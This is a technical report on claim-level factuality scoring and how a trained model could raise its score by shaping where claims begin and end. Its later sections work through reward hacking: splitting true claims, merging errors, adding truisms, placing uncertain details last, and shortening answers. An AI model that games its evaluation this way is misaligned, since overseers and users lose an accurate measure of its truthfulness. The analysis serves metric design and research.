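# How a graded model can game claim-level scoring by controlling where claims begin and end

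## How claim-level scoring works and who draws the boundaries

In claim-level scoring, an evaluator breaks a language model's long answer into short statements, checks each one against evidence and combines the verdicts into a single score. Researchers use the score mainly to measure factuality, meaning how much of what a model writes is true, and since at least 2024 they have also used it to train models.

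The *graded model* writes the answer, a *decomposer* turns it into a list of claims, and a *verifier* judges each claim. The decomposer and the verifier are usually language models too. An answer's *segmentation* is how many claims it contains and where each begins and ends. The score depends on the segmentation, and the graded model has some influence over it, if only through its choice of words. Training may push the model to use that influence to raise its score without making its answers more accurate.

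The reason to score individual claims is that long answers are usually right in part, and so are many single sentences. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT biographies, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. An evaluator who grades by the sentence can add a "partly supported" label, but annotators tend to disagree about when it applies. The evaluator can instead require everything in the text to be supported, but that throws away most of the information. Under this strict rule, the paper's two example machine-written biographies of the actress Bridget Moynahan both get zero, although the evidence supports two thirds of the claims in one and a tenth in the other.

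### One biography through the pipeline

Take an invented answer to a request for a biography:

> Ilse Marrant was a Belgian botanist and illustrator, born in Ghent in 1902. She catalogued the orchids of Java and won the Royal Garden Medal in 1951.

The decomposer receives this text, often one sentence at a time, along with instructions and a few worked examples. It might return eight claims: Ilse Marrant was Belgian; she was a botanist; she was an illustrator; she was born in Ghent; she was born in 1902; she catalogued the orchids of Java; she won the Royal Garden Medal; she won it in 1951. A careful list would use her name in place of every "she", because the next stage receives each claim separately.

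In the retrieval stage, the system fetches passages for each claim from Wikipedia or a web search, commonly using the claim itself as the query. The verifier then compares the claim with the passages and outputs "supported" or "unsupported". If the sources give Bruges as the birthplace and 1953 as the year of the medal, six claims pass and two fail.

A claim can be "unsupported" without being false. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, had annotators compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55 percent of the claims, contradicted under 3 percent, and were inconclusive for the rest. Song and colleagues therefore merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one category, so a true claim that is hard to look up lowers the graded model's score as much as a false one.

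The last stage is aggregation, and the simplest aggregation rule is *factual precision*:

P = S / T

where T is the number of claims the decomposer extracted and S the number the verifier found supported. Ilse Marrant's biography scores 6/8, or 0.75. Precision alone gives full marks to an answer that makes one safe claim and stops, so many evaluators combine it with a recall term, R = min(S/K, 1), which grows with the number of supported claims and is full once there are K of them. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

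F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

with a score of zero if no claim is supported. At K = 10 the biography has a recall of 0.6 and an F1@K of 0.67. At K = 6 recall is full and the same biography scores 0.86.

K has no natural value. The original metric based it on the answer length that people prefer. In *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of extracted claims across all the answers being compared, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. With a median, a model's score depends on which other models are in the pool. Amatya, Setty and colleagues found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) that changing the pool moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

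Whatever the value of K, both formulas depend on S and T, which are counts of claims. A different decomposer might have kept each event in the biography whole and returned four claims: she was a Belgian botanist and illustrator; she was born in Ghent in 1902; she catalogued the orchids of Java; she won the medal in 1951. Two of the four contain an error, so precision is 0.5 instead of 0.75. The text and the evidence are the same, and neither list is obviously wrong.

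### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Most claim-level scoring today descends from three systems published in 2023 and 2024.

FActScore, the earliest, checks biographies against Wikipedia. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, splits the text into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information, though this definition is hard to apply. The score is factual precision, the share of these facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the prompts the graded model did not decline. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source reimplementation, restates the method's assumptions that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a given fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. The score does not measure recall, and Min and colleagues warned that a model may score higher by abstaining often or writing fewer facts. The extractor also takes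 everything in the text, including opinions, and does not replace pronouns with names. Song and colleagues cite one extracted "fact", "His notable film credits include The Game", which gives a search engine no way to identify the person.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei and colleagues, 2024), extended the method beyond biographies. It reuses FActScore's extraction prompt with little change, then adds a revision step that replaces vague references with names and a relevance check that drops claims unrelated to the question. It uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia and F1@K instead of precision alone. SAFE still extracts unverifiable material, and it sometimes splits text into very small claims. From one passage it produced both "Longwood House is a place" and "Longwood House is a Napoleonic Museum". Its relevance check also discards some claims that a verifier could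 have judged. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) manually reviewed the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from a single 19-sentence answer and judged 39 of them faulty, though one answer is too small a sample to give that rate much weight.

Song and colleagues' VeriScore extracts only *verifiable* claims, each describing one event or state with the details needed to identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" stays a single claim, where FActScore's rule would suggest three. The extractor processes the answer one sentence at a time, using up to three earlier sentences and one later one to resolve pronouns. It skips advice, opinions and fiction. Annotators preferred VeriScore's claim list to SAFE's in 93 percent of 360 judgements, but Song and colleagues had asked them which list had the least unverifiable content, and VeriScore is designed to remove such content.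 VeriScore doesn't check relevance, so a true statement counts in full whether or not it answers the question.

All three are still in use at the end of 2026, but in different ways. VeriScore is still used as a metric. It is the primary measure in *Only Say What You Know*, with GPT-5 running the pipeline, and Amatya and colleagues used it to score five training methods. *TriQua* (2026) treats it as one of its two closest rivals. FActScore is still used partly for its prompts and its formula. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI took questions from FActScore and from LongFact, the prompt set that accompanied SAFE, but used its own extractor, the o3 model, which lists every claim relevant to the prompt. Other instances of o3 then check the claims in batches of ten. SAFE now appears mostly as a baseline, for instance in *ElementCheck* (2026) and *EAVer* (2026).

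Much of the newer work aims to reduce the time and computation that scoring takes. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriScore needs 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verification calls for an average answer, which take about 100 seconds in all. It proposes instead a small fine-tuned model that outputs the claims and the verdicts in one pass. *EAVer* groups related claims so that they can share evidence. Both methods still turn an answer into a list of claims, so both have to decide where each claim begins and ends.

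### From metric to reward

People use claim-level scores in three ways. The mildest is to report the score only as a metric, and readers can allow for its gaps if the right figures appear beside it. Min and colleagues recommended reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts along with FActScore. OpenAI does something similar in *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 system card. It shows that gpt-5-thinking gets 4.5 percent of its claims wrong, against 12.7 percent for o3, but makes slightly fewer correct claims per answer, 7.2 against 7.7.

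Researchers also use the score to select training data. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, sampled ten answers to each prompt, ran VeriScore on all of them and picked the pair with the widest gap in factual precision. They then applied direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the better answer of each pair more likely relative to the worse one. They accepted a pair only if the two answers differed in length by no more than about a tenth, because more precise answers tend to be shorter and without the limit the model learned to be brief. *FactAlign* (2024) used a related method without pairs. According to Amatya and colleagues, it counted an answer as desirable when its F1@100 exceeded the model's own average. *FactAlign* also used F1@100 as its main measure of the trained model.

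In *online reinforcement learning*, the score becomes the reward. The model in training, called the *policy*, answers a prompt, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Then it answers again. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) describes an early version, in which one model, trained on FActScore's output, split answers into facts and another predicted whether each fact was true. Chen and colleagues used VeriScore itself to score answers during training, after cutting its running time from two minutes per answer to under five seconds. Their reward adds a smoothed form of precision, a bonus that grows slowly with the number of supported claims, and a bonus for answers that a language-model judge prefers to those of a reference model.

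Their algorithm, a variant of group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to one prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose the task is to write the biography of Ilse Marrant, the reward is plain precision, and the group holds two drafts with the same facts and the same two errors. Because the drafts are worded differently, the decomposer splits one into eight claims and the other into four. They score 0.75 and 0.5, with an average of 0.625, so the eight-claim draft gets an advantage of +0.125 and the four-claim draft gets −0.125. The update makes the eight-claim wording more likely without teaching the policy anything about botany.

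One such update has little effect, but training makes many of them and reinforces any feature of the text that reliably goes with a higher score. The policy therefore moves towards flaws that would be tolerable in a metric used only for evaluation. The best-documented flaw is the failure to measure recall. Min and colleagues could handle it with a recommendation about reporting, but Chen and colleagues found that a policy rewarded for factuality alone drifts towards short answers with little detail. The published accuracy figures for these metrics are limited evidence of their accuracy during training. FActScore's automatic version came within 2 percentage points of human annotators on biographies from models that had not been trained against it. Training against a metric changes the text a policy produces, and more of that text will be the kind the metric wrongly scores too high.

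This can happen without the policy understanding the scoring or wanting a higher score, because training selects for outputs that score well. Researchers call the result *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI makes the same point about graders in general, saying that models may learn to "trick" fallible ones because successful attempts earn a high reward. Although both "reward hacking" and "gaming" suggest a plan, this report uses "gaming" only to describe what happens to the text and the score, and leaves open whether the model internally represents the trick.

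### Three degrees of control over segmentation

How far a policy can shift the boundaries depends on the training set-up, and existing set-ups differ a good deal.

In the most common arrangement, the policy controls only its phrasing. In Chen and colleagues' setup, for example, the policy writes ordinary prose, and a separate model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, extracts and verifies the claims. The policy has no access to the claim list and can influence the extractor only through its answer. Phrasing still matters a good deal, because what the extractor returns can depend on whether two facts share a sentence, or whether a date is in a subordinate clause or stands by itself.

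Other systems let the policy write the markers that define the units. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) scores steps of mathematical reasoning rather than factual claims. The policy encloses each step in a pair of tags, and a process reward model, which grades reasoning step by step, follows those tags. In one of the paper's reward formulas, 40 percent of the reward is the number of steps graded correct divided by the number of steps the policy marked off. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores prose by the sentence. The policy gives each sentence it writes a confidence score from 0 to 10, an outside model rates how correct the sentence is, and the reward averages how well the two agree across sentences. Each sentence counts once in that average, however many facts it contains, and the policy decides where it ends.

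A policy has the most control over claim boundaries when it decomposes its own answer. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system. The policy splits its answer into sentences and extracts the factual statements from each. It then compares every statement with retrieved documents, assigns one of five labels from "correct" to "wrong", and rates how informative the statement is on a five-point scale. A matching algorithm traces these judgements back to the words of the answer, where they become rewards. Because the rewards apply to the answer and not to the decomposition, training does not directly reward the policy for producing a convenient list of claims. But the same weights produce both, so every update that changes how the policy answers can also change how it decomposes the next answer.

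## What counts as one claim, and how far decomposers disagree

If every answer had a correct number of claims, a policy that shifted the boundaries would only be causing the decomposer to make mistakes, and a better decomposer would put them right. None of the definitions in use supplies such a number. Consider a sentence of the kind that opens many biographies:

> Michael Collins, born on 31 October 1930, is a retired American astronaut and test pilot who served as Command Module Pilot on Apollo 11 in 1969.

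### One sentence, three to thirteen claims

A reader who follows FActScore's rule of one piece of information per claim might list seven claims: Collins was born on 31 October 1930; he is retired; he is American; he is an astronaut; he is a test pilot; he was Command Module Pilot on Apollo 11; he served in 1969. Another reader could split the date into three claims, or count "retired astronaut" as one, without breaking the rule.

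Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, tried to pin down what a piece is. They start from Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which an atomic fact is a property of one individual or a relation between individuals. To this they add "neo-Davidsonian" analysis, which builds on the philosopher Donald Davidson's work and treats events as individuals too. A sentence then breaks up into one-place and two-place statements joined by "and". The end of the Collins sentence becomes roughly

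∃e [service(e) ∧ agent(e, Collins) ∧ mission(e, Apollo 11) ∧ role(e, Command Module Pilot) ∧ year(e, 1969)]

In words: there was a period of service, Collins performed it, it was on Apollo 11, and so on.

Wanner and colleagues applied these principles by hand to the 21 worked examples that guide FActScore's decomposer. They split one example, nearly the same as the sentence above, into thirteen claims. Three of them cover the month, day and year of Collins's birth. Others state that Apollo 11 had a Command Module Pilot, that the mission was active in 1969, and that Collins's day of birth came before the year he took part.

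Two of the thirteen claims contain the year 1969, so a single wrong year would count as two errors. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held a theory similar to Russell's, wanted his elementary propositions to be logically independent. He later gave the theory up, partly because statements about colour are not independent, since a spot that is red cannot also be green. Wanner and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping independence and requiring only that the sentence assert each claim, but their definition therefore allows one fact to be counted several times.

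Research on decomposers trained to suit a verifier defines a claim's atomicity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of pieces of information it contains. A claim with one piece scores 0, and each half of an evenly split claim scores 1 less than the whole. The Collins sentence scores log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 on the first list and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 on the second. The formula takes the number of pieces as an input, so it can't settle a dispute about what the pieces are.

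A decomposer whose claims have to make sense on their own, as VeriScore's do, tends to split text into fewer claims. It might return three: "The American astronaut Michael Collins was born on 31 October 1930"; "The American astronaut Michael Collins is a retired test pilot"; and "The American astronaut Michael Collins was Command Module Pilot on Apollo 11 in 1969." "American" and "astronaut" no longer get separate verdicts, because they now identify which Michael Collins is meant.

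### Splitting a claim and keeping its context

The longer claims include details that identify the subject. Without them, a verifier could mark a claim as supported after reading about the wrong person. For example, "Michael Collins was born in October" is true of both the astronaut and the Irish revolutionary leader. *Decontextualisation* means rewriting a claim so that it can stand alone, but every detail added to identify the subject could itself be false.

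*DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) illustrates this with a made-up biography that places the film director Quentin Tarantino in 1930s cinema. Splitting the sentence first gives three claims: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential in directing. Two of them are true. If the system then rewrites each claim to stand alone, it adds the 1930s to all three ("Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director"), which makes them all false. Rewriting before splitting gives four claims, three of them true, but one of the true claims, that Tarantino is an American filmmaker, repeats an earlier sentence. The same sentence therefore scores 0.67 after splitting alone, 0 after splitting and then rewriting, and 0.75 after rewriting and then splitting, although both steps are meant only to prepare the text for scoring.

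Their remedy, DnDScore, gives the verifier a short and a long version of each claim. The verifier has to judge the short one and may use the long one only to work out what the short one refers to. Across several combinations of splitting, rewriting and verifying, the average score on the biographies from the original FActScore study ranged from 33.0 to 61.5 percent.

Much of that range has little to do with how finely the system cut the text. Splitting alone gave 33.0 percent, and rewriting the same claims to make sense on their own gave 46.0 percent, with an average of 43.5 claims per biography in both cases. When short claims were compared with their rewritten versions, about 16 percent of verdicts changed from unsupported to supported and about 3 percent changed the other way. Nearly half of the changes to supported involved replacing a pronoun. The verifier, a small Llama model with 7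 billion parameters, seems often to have rejected claims only because it could not resolve the pronoun. The higher score here probably reflects fewer failures of that kind, although rewriting before splitting also raises scores by repeating background facts.

*TriQua* keeps the context but scores it separately. It stores a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and attaches any conditions as *qualifiers*. Its example is a short text stating that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has 64.5 million people, excluding its overseas departments. VeriScore turns this into two sentences. RefChecker produces four plain triples, including the awkward statement that "France's population of 64.5 million" was "recorded in" 2026. TriQua extracts two triples and attaches two qualifiers to the second, one for the year and one for the exclusion. It counts each triple and each qualifier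 as one unit, for a total of four. If only the year is wrong, VeriScore's version scores 1/2 and TriQua's scores 3/4.

One of the paper's tests changes only the unit being scored. On 157 ChatGPT biographies with human verdicts, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 0.082 on average. When the evaluators kept the same extracted facts but gave each whole fact a single verdict, the average difference rose to 0.092. This favours the finer unit, but the human scores were themselves proportions of FActScore-style atomic facts, which gave an advantage to a metric that counts small units.

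Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that readers are poor judges of whether a claim has enough context. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if he said so in a podcast about electric vehicles and opposes regulation elsewhere, a fact-checker may find the other statements and mark the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore write a version of each claim with as much context as possible, retrieve evidence for both versions, and compare the verdicts. Across four decomposers and two search engines, the verdicts differed for roughly 11 to 14 percent of claims. Their own decomposer, Claimify, did slightly better than the others on most comparisons. Unlike the others, it drops a whole sentence, including any clear parts, if it cannot resolve an ambiguity in it.

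### Why there is no neutral count

Metropolitansky and Larson leave atomicity out of their evaluation. They judge a decomposer on whether the source text entails its claims, whether the claims cover what is verifiable and omit what isn't, and whether they keep enough context. They argue that atomicity has no clear endpoint. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits into one claim for each state, but it could be split further into claims such as "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". They add that earlier studies had not found finer claims to be consistently better for fact-checking.

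The decision is sensible for comparing decomposers, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. To measure coverage, they have a language model break each sentence into "elements" and check which of them the claims include, and that list of elements is itself a decomposition. They use the same elements for every method, so the comparison is fair, but a different list would have given different coverage figures.

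A result from philosophy suggests that a rule about when to stop splitting claims would not be enough to solve the problem. In the early 1970s, philosophers were trying to explain how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another, and one natural proposal was to count the basic statements each theory gets right. David Miller showed in 1974 that the answer depends on which statements we treat as basic. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Forecast A, "cold, rainy and windy", makes one mistake, and forecast B, "cold, dry and still", makes three.

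The weather can also be described in another language, in which weather is *Minnesotan* if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and *Arizonan* if it is both hot and windy or neither.

| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Minnesotan | Arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Forecast A | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Forecast B | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Someone whose basic words are "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" can say everything that a speaker of the first language can. But in this language A makes three mistakes and B makes one, so their ranking reverses even though the forecasts and the facts are the same.

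The usual reply is that some vocabularies are privileged. Rain is a real feature of the world that people can observe directly, whereas "Minnesotan" is a logical trick. Miller answered that the two vocabularies are logically symmetric. "Minnesotan" means "hot if and only if rainy", but "rainy" can equally be defined as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", so speakers of either language can call the other's words contrived. Anyone who prefers the first language needs a reason from outside logic, such as what we can measure or which properties appear in scientific laws.

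The reply has some force for claim-level scoring, since biographers do not write in Minnesotan and decomposers split text along the lines of ordinary words. But ordinary language still leaves choices of the same kind. Suppose one answer says that a botanist was born in 1902 and died in 1970, and another says that she was born in 1902 and died aged 68. Ignoring exact birthdays, the two answers are equivalent. If she was really born in 1900 and died in 1970, the first answer gets one of its two claims right and the second gets none, since she died aged 70. If she was born in 1900 and died in 1968, the first gets none right and the second gets one. Dates and ages are equally natural to report, so appealing to a privileged vocabulary does not help.

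Saying that an answer contains eight claims therefore means that a particular decomposer, with a particular prompt, returns eight claims for that wording. Using one decomposer for every answer makes the counts more comparable, but they still depend on the wording, because a decomposer mostly follows the text it is given. In the botanist example, whoever writes the answer determines the basic statements by choosing between dates and ages.

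### How much the decomposer changes the score

Wanner and colleagues isolated the effect of the decomposer by splitting the same biographies with several decomposers and passing all the claims to the same verifier. The biographies were the 500 that each of 12 language models had written for the original FActScore study.

They also wanted to know which decomposition was best, so they proposed *DecompScore*, the average number of claims per text that their source sentences support. A language model checks each claim against its source sentence instead of Wikipedia.

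| Decomposer | Claims per biography | DecompScore | FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russellian and neo-Davidsonian examples | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0 |
| FActScore's examples, told to split as much as possible | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9 |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3 |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8 |
| WiCE (made for Wikipedia sentences) | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
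| PredPatt (grammatical rules, tidied by a language model) | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 |

The averages run from 24.1 to 35.3 percent, but without PredPatt the range shrinks to 2.3 points. Only 86 percent of PredPatt's claims follow from the sentence they came from, and some are odd, such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The decomposers that produce the most and the fewest claims have the same average, 33.0 percent. Finer splitting does not reliably raise or lower precision, because it multiplies both true and false claims, and the balance depends on where the errors are.

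The instruction in the prompt mattered less than the worked examples. Telling the model to split as much as possible added only 0.3 claims to the average, because the examples stayed the same. But the decomposer did not always follow the examples. The Russellian examples split dates into month, day and year, yet the decomposer that used them kept the date whole in a test sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death. Wanner and colleagues found 15 claims in that sentence by hand. Their decomposer returned eight, FActScore's six and WiCE's five.

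DecompScore ranks the Russellian decomposer first by a wide margin, but the measure favours decomposers that produce more claims. Its formula doesn't penalise repetition, and Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows its best value for a given text. In the DnDScore experiments, they filtered duplicated facts out of the Russellian decomposer's output, which cut the average from 43.5 claims to 24.0. Across all their combinations of splitting and rewriting, the averages ranged from 36.0 to 45.5 claims before filtering and from 19.8 to 24.1 after it. A good part of the disagreement about how many claims a text contains therefore comes from differences in how often decomposers repeat them.

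Decomposers also disagree about what deserves checking. When Metropolitansky and Larson tested decomposers on long answers from Microsoft Copilot, their samples contained 7,420 claims from VeriScore, 12,406 from Claimify, 22,786 from SAFE and 27,717 from the DnDScore paper's combined splitting and rewriting prompt. VeriScore has a strict test of what is verifiable, and its claims covered only 56 percent of the verifiable elements. The DnDScore prompt covered 92 percent but also included most of the unverifiable material. People find this decision hard too. Three annotators who judged whether sentences contained a factual claim began with an agreement of 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and reached 0.72 after practice. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims extracted by VeriScore, and both judged that 24 of them were not claims.

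Decomposers also differ much more on single sentences than their averages over hundreds of biographies suggest. Wanner and colleagues examined a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's early aptitude for mathematics and the two mathematics degrees he earned in 1948 at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. If only the year were wrong, WiCE's list would score a precision of 0.50, because two of its four claims contain the year. The Russellian decomposer's list would score 0.67, the parse-based one 0.80, and FActScore's 0.89. A reward for a single answer depends on only a handful of sentences like this one, without the averaging that made the totals in the table so similar.

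### When splitting helps the verifier

One could choose the granularity that lets the verifier reach the most correct verdicts. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested whether such a granularity exists. Their system labeled a whole text as supported or unsupported, either by checking it in one piece or by splitting it, checking the parts and combining the results. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts. Random guessing scores 50 percent.

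| Texts and verifier | Not split | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

On short Wikipedia claims, splitting helped the weak verifier a little and did real damage to the strong one. On longer answers, moderate splitting gave small gains, while FActScore's finer splitting cost GPT-4o-mini more than seven points. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let A(k) be the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity k. Checking the original text succeeds at a rate of about

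A(k_original) × (1 − e)

where e is the chance that the search returns misleading evidence. Checking the parts succeeds at about

A(k_part) × (1 − E)

where E combines the search errors for all the parts with any errors made in the splitting. The parts are simpler, so A goes up, but there are more of them, so E goes up too. A strong verifier has little to gain from simpler text and still suffers from the larger E. Hu and colleagues did not measure E, so the formula organises the results more than it predicts them.

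They did test its main consequence. They told GPT-4o to split passages of one to nine sentences into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For five-sentence passages, it rose from 0.75 to 0.86 at three or four claims, then dropped to 0.79 at nine. The best number of claims never exceeded the number of sentences, so the best splits were far coarser than those FActScore's rule would produce.

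Results with newer verifiers have not overturned this. In *TriQua*, published in August 2026, Qwen3.5 models checked short claims against supplied evidence. Direct checking beat all three decomposers overall, though TriQua came within 0.3 points of it with the largest model. This setting favours direct checking because the models did not have to search for evidence, and narrower claims might have improved a search. These experiments also use one verdict for a whole text. An evaluator who wants to know what share of a long answer is true still has to divide it somehow, and the results suggest only that very small pieces make the individual verdicts worse.

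Hu and colleagues found that FActScore's decomposer tends to split text too finely, which creates redundant and ambiguous claims, whereas VeriScore's tends to leave out context. When they had a model look for such errors and revise the claim list, but kept the same verifier, FActScore's accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9 to 67.0 percent.

### Random and systematic disagreement

The same decomposer can also split the same answer differently from one run to the next. In their October 2026 reproduction study of factuality training methods, Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. Scores also varied when they evaluated one model twice with SAFE on 64 prompts. F1@100 differed by 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 5.0. That interval contains the 2.7-point gain they had first measured for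 *FactAlign*'s released model over its base model. When they then scored both models together on the same 190 prompts, the gain was again 2.7 points, but with an interval from 1.3 to 4.2. The search and the verifier also vary between runs, so not all of this noise comes from splitting.

Variation of this kind is a nuisance, but a manageable one. Write the score of an answer in a single run as

score = q + b + ε

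where q is the precision under whatever claim list the evaluator takes as the reference, b is the amount by which the decomposer's habits raise or lower the score for this particular wording, and ε is the accident of the run, with an average of zero. Averaging n independent runs divides the variance of ε by n. In training, ε makes the reward noisier and learning slower, and if a method picks the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to form a training pair, some of those picks will be luck. It does not favour any style of writing, so there is nothing in it for a policy to learn.

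Averaging does not remove the habits in b, however, and they depend on the text. FActScore's list for the Nash sentence shows one. The decomposer first claims that Nash earned his degrees in mathematics, then that he earned them at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, then that he earned them there in 1948. Each new claim repeats the earlier details, so an early detail appears in more claims than a late one. A wrong year, which comes last, makes one of the nine claims false and gives a precision of 0.89, while a wrong subject for the degrees makes six false and gives 0.33. Wanner and colleagues trace this habit to FActScore's worked examples, so it should recur in other sentences. A policy rewarded using this decomposer would gain by putting its least certain details last.

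The ranking of whole models is fairly stable across decomposers. Four of the six decomposers in the table of averages put all 12 models in the same order. WiCE swapped two pairs of neighbours, and only PredPatt changed the top model, moving GPT-4 from first to third. But these models were far apart, with scores from about 13 to 56 percent under most of the decomposers, and changing the decomposer did not shift every score equally. Replacing FActScore's decomposer with the Russellian one lowered GPT-4's score by 4.8 points and raised that of StableLM, the weakest model, by 0.3. Shifts of that size could reverse the order of two models whose scores are as close as those of successive versions of one model in training often are.

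The choice of K behaves in much the same way. It can move F1@K by more than 0.1, a bigger shift than training produced in any method that still wrote full answers, yet the order of all six models stayed the same when Amatya and colleagues raised K from 5 to 29. However, the only significant gain among the full-answer methods disappeared when one extra training run raised K from 20 to 23 for biographies and from 19 to 21 for the other prompts. The ranking was more sensitive to the source of evidence than to K. Checking the claims against Wikipedia instead of web search moved two methods from below the untrained model to above it.

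Group-relative reinforcement learning makes a much closer comparison than any of these. A shift that affects every draft in the group equally cancels out, leaving only the part of b that varies with wording. Two drafts of the Nash sentence might each contain one mistake, at the end in one draft and near the start in the other. With FActScore's decomposer, their scores could then differ by half a point on a scale from 0 to 1.

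## How the scoring formula rewards splitting, merging and adding claims

Changes in segmentation can do harm because the common aggregation rules don't cancel them out. This is easiest to see with a verifier that never makes a mistake, because every change in the score then comes from the arithmetic.

Take an answer with ten claims, six true and four false. Its factual precision is 6/10, or 60 percent. Three rewrites raise it:

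- Adding ten truisms, such as "botanists study plants", gives 16/20, or 80 percent.
- Splitting each of the six true claims in two gives 12/16, or 75 percent.
- Merging the four false claims into one long false claim gives 6/7, or 86 percent.

None of these changes gives the reader new information or removes any of the four errors. A policy scores 22/23, or 96 percent, by making all three.

### When an added claim raises the average

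Suppose an answer has T claims, S of them true, and the policy adds one more that has a probability p of being true. The expected precision becomes

(S + p) / (T + 1)

which is greater than S/T exactly when p > S/T. A new claim therefore helps if it is more likely to be true than the average claim already there. Adding a truism or splitting a true claim adds a claim with p close to 1. Merging false claims works by the same rule in reverse, since it removes claims with p = 0.

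Some changes in segmentation lower the score. Merging two of the true claims gives 5/9, and splitting a false claim so that both halves repeat the error gives 6/11. But if only one detail of a false claim is wrong, splitting off the correct part gives 7/11. An answer scores highest when it splits its true content into many claims and packs its errors into few. Doubling the number of both true and false claims has no effect, because 12/20 is still 60 percent. This fits Wanner and colleagues' finding that decomposers producing very different numbers of claims gave similar average scores.

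The threshold for adding a claim is the current precision, so it moves with the score. At 30 percent precision, a policy gains by adding a guess that has a 40 percent chance of being right, but at 95 percent it loses by adding a claim it is 90 percent sure of, even if the reader would want to know it. An average can't be higher than its highest member, so the policy maximizes its expected score by stating only its most certain claim. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) lists short answers and trivially true filler among the known faults of factuality scoring, and both follow from this threshold.

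Models drift towards short answers because some of their claims are more certain than others, and each time a model drops the least certain one, its expected precision goes up. Chen and colleagues explain the drift by pointing out that a model can state one correct fact much more easily than fifty without a mistake. That is true but incomplete, because if every claim has a 90 percent chance of being true, an answer with fifty claims has the same expected precision as an answer with one, although it has only a 0.5 percent chance of being flawless.

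The precision of an answer with no claims is a matter of convention. Amatya and colleagues set it to zero. A model trained with FAITH, one of the methods they tested, replied in about one word. Its precision on general factual instructions was 0.101 under their convention and 0.781 when they excluded answers with no claims. On biographies, it had the highest precision of the models they compared, with an average of 0.4 supported claims per answer.

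### Sums, detail bonuses and F1@K

An evaluator can add up the verdicts instead of averaging them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a rule of this kind for beliefs, which gives R points for a true one and takes away W points for a false one. Applied to claims, adding one changes the expected total by pR − (1 − p)W, which is positive when

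p > W / (R + W)

With R = 1 and W = 2, the policy should state any claim to which it assigns a probability above two thirds. This threshold depends only on R and W, not on how good the rest of the answer is, which is an improvement on the average. But every additional true claim earns another R, without limit.

The table below shows how the ten-claim answer and its rewrites score under the sum, with R = W = 1, and under several other rules. The last column is for an answer consisting of one truism.

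| Rule | Original | Truisms added | True claims split | False claims merged | One truism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, S/T | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 2 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Smoothed precision, S/(T+1) | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Detail bonus, log(1+S) | 1.95 | 2.83 | 2.56 | 1.95 | 0.69 |
| F1@10 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

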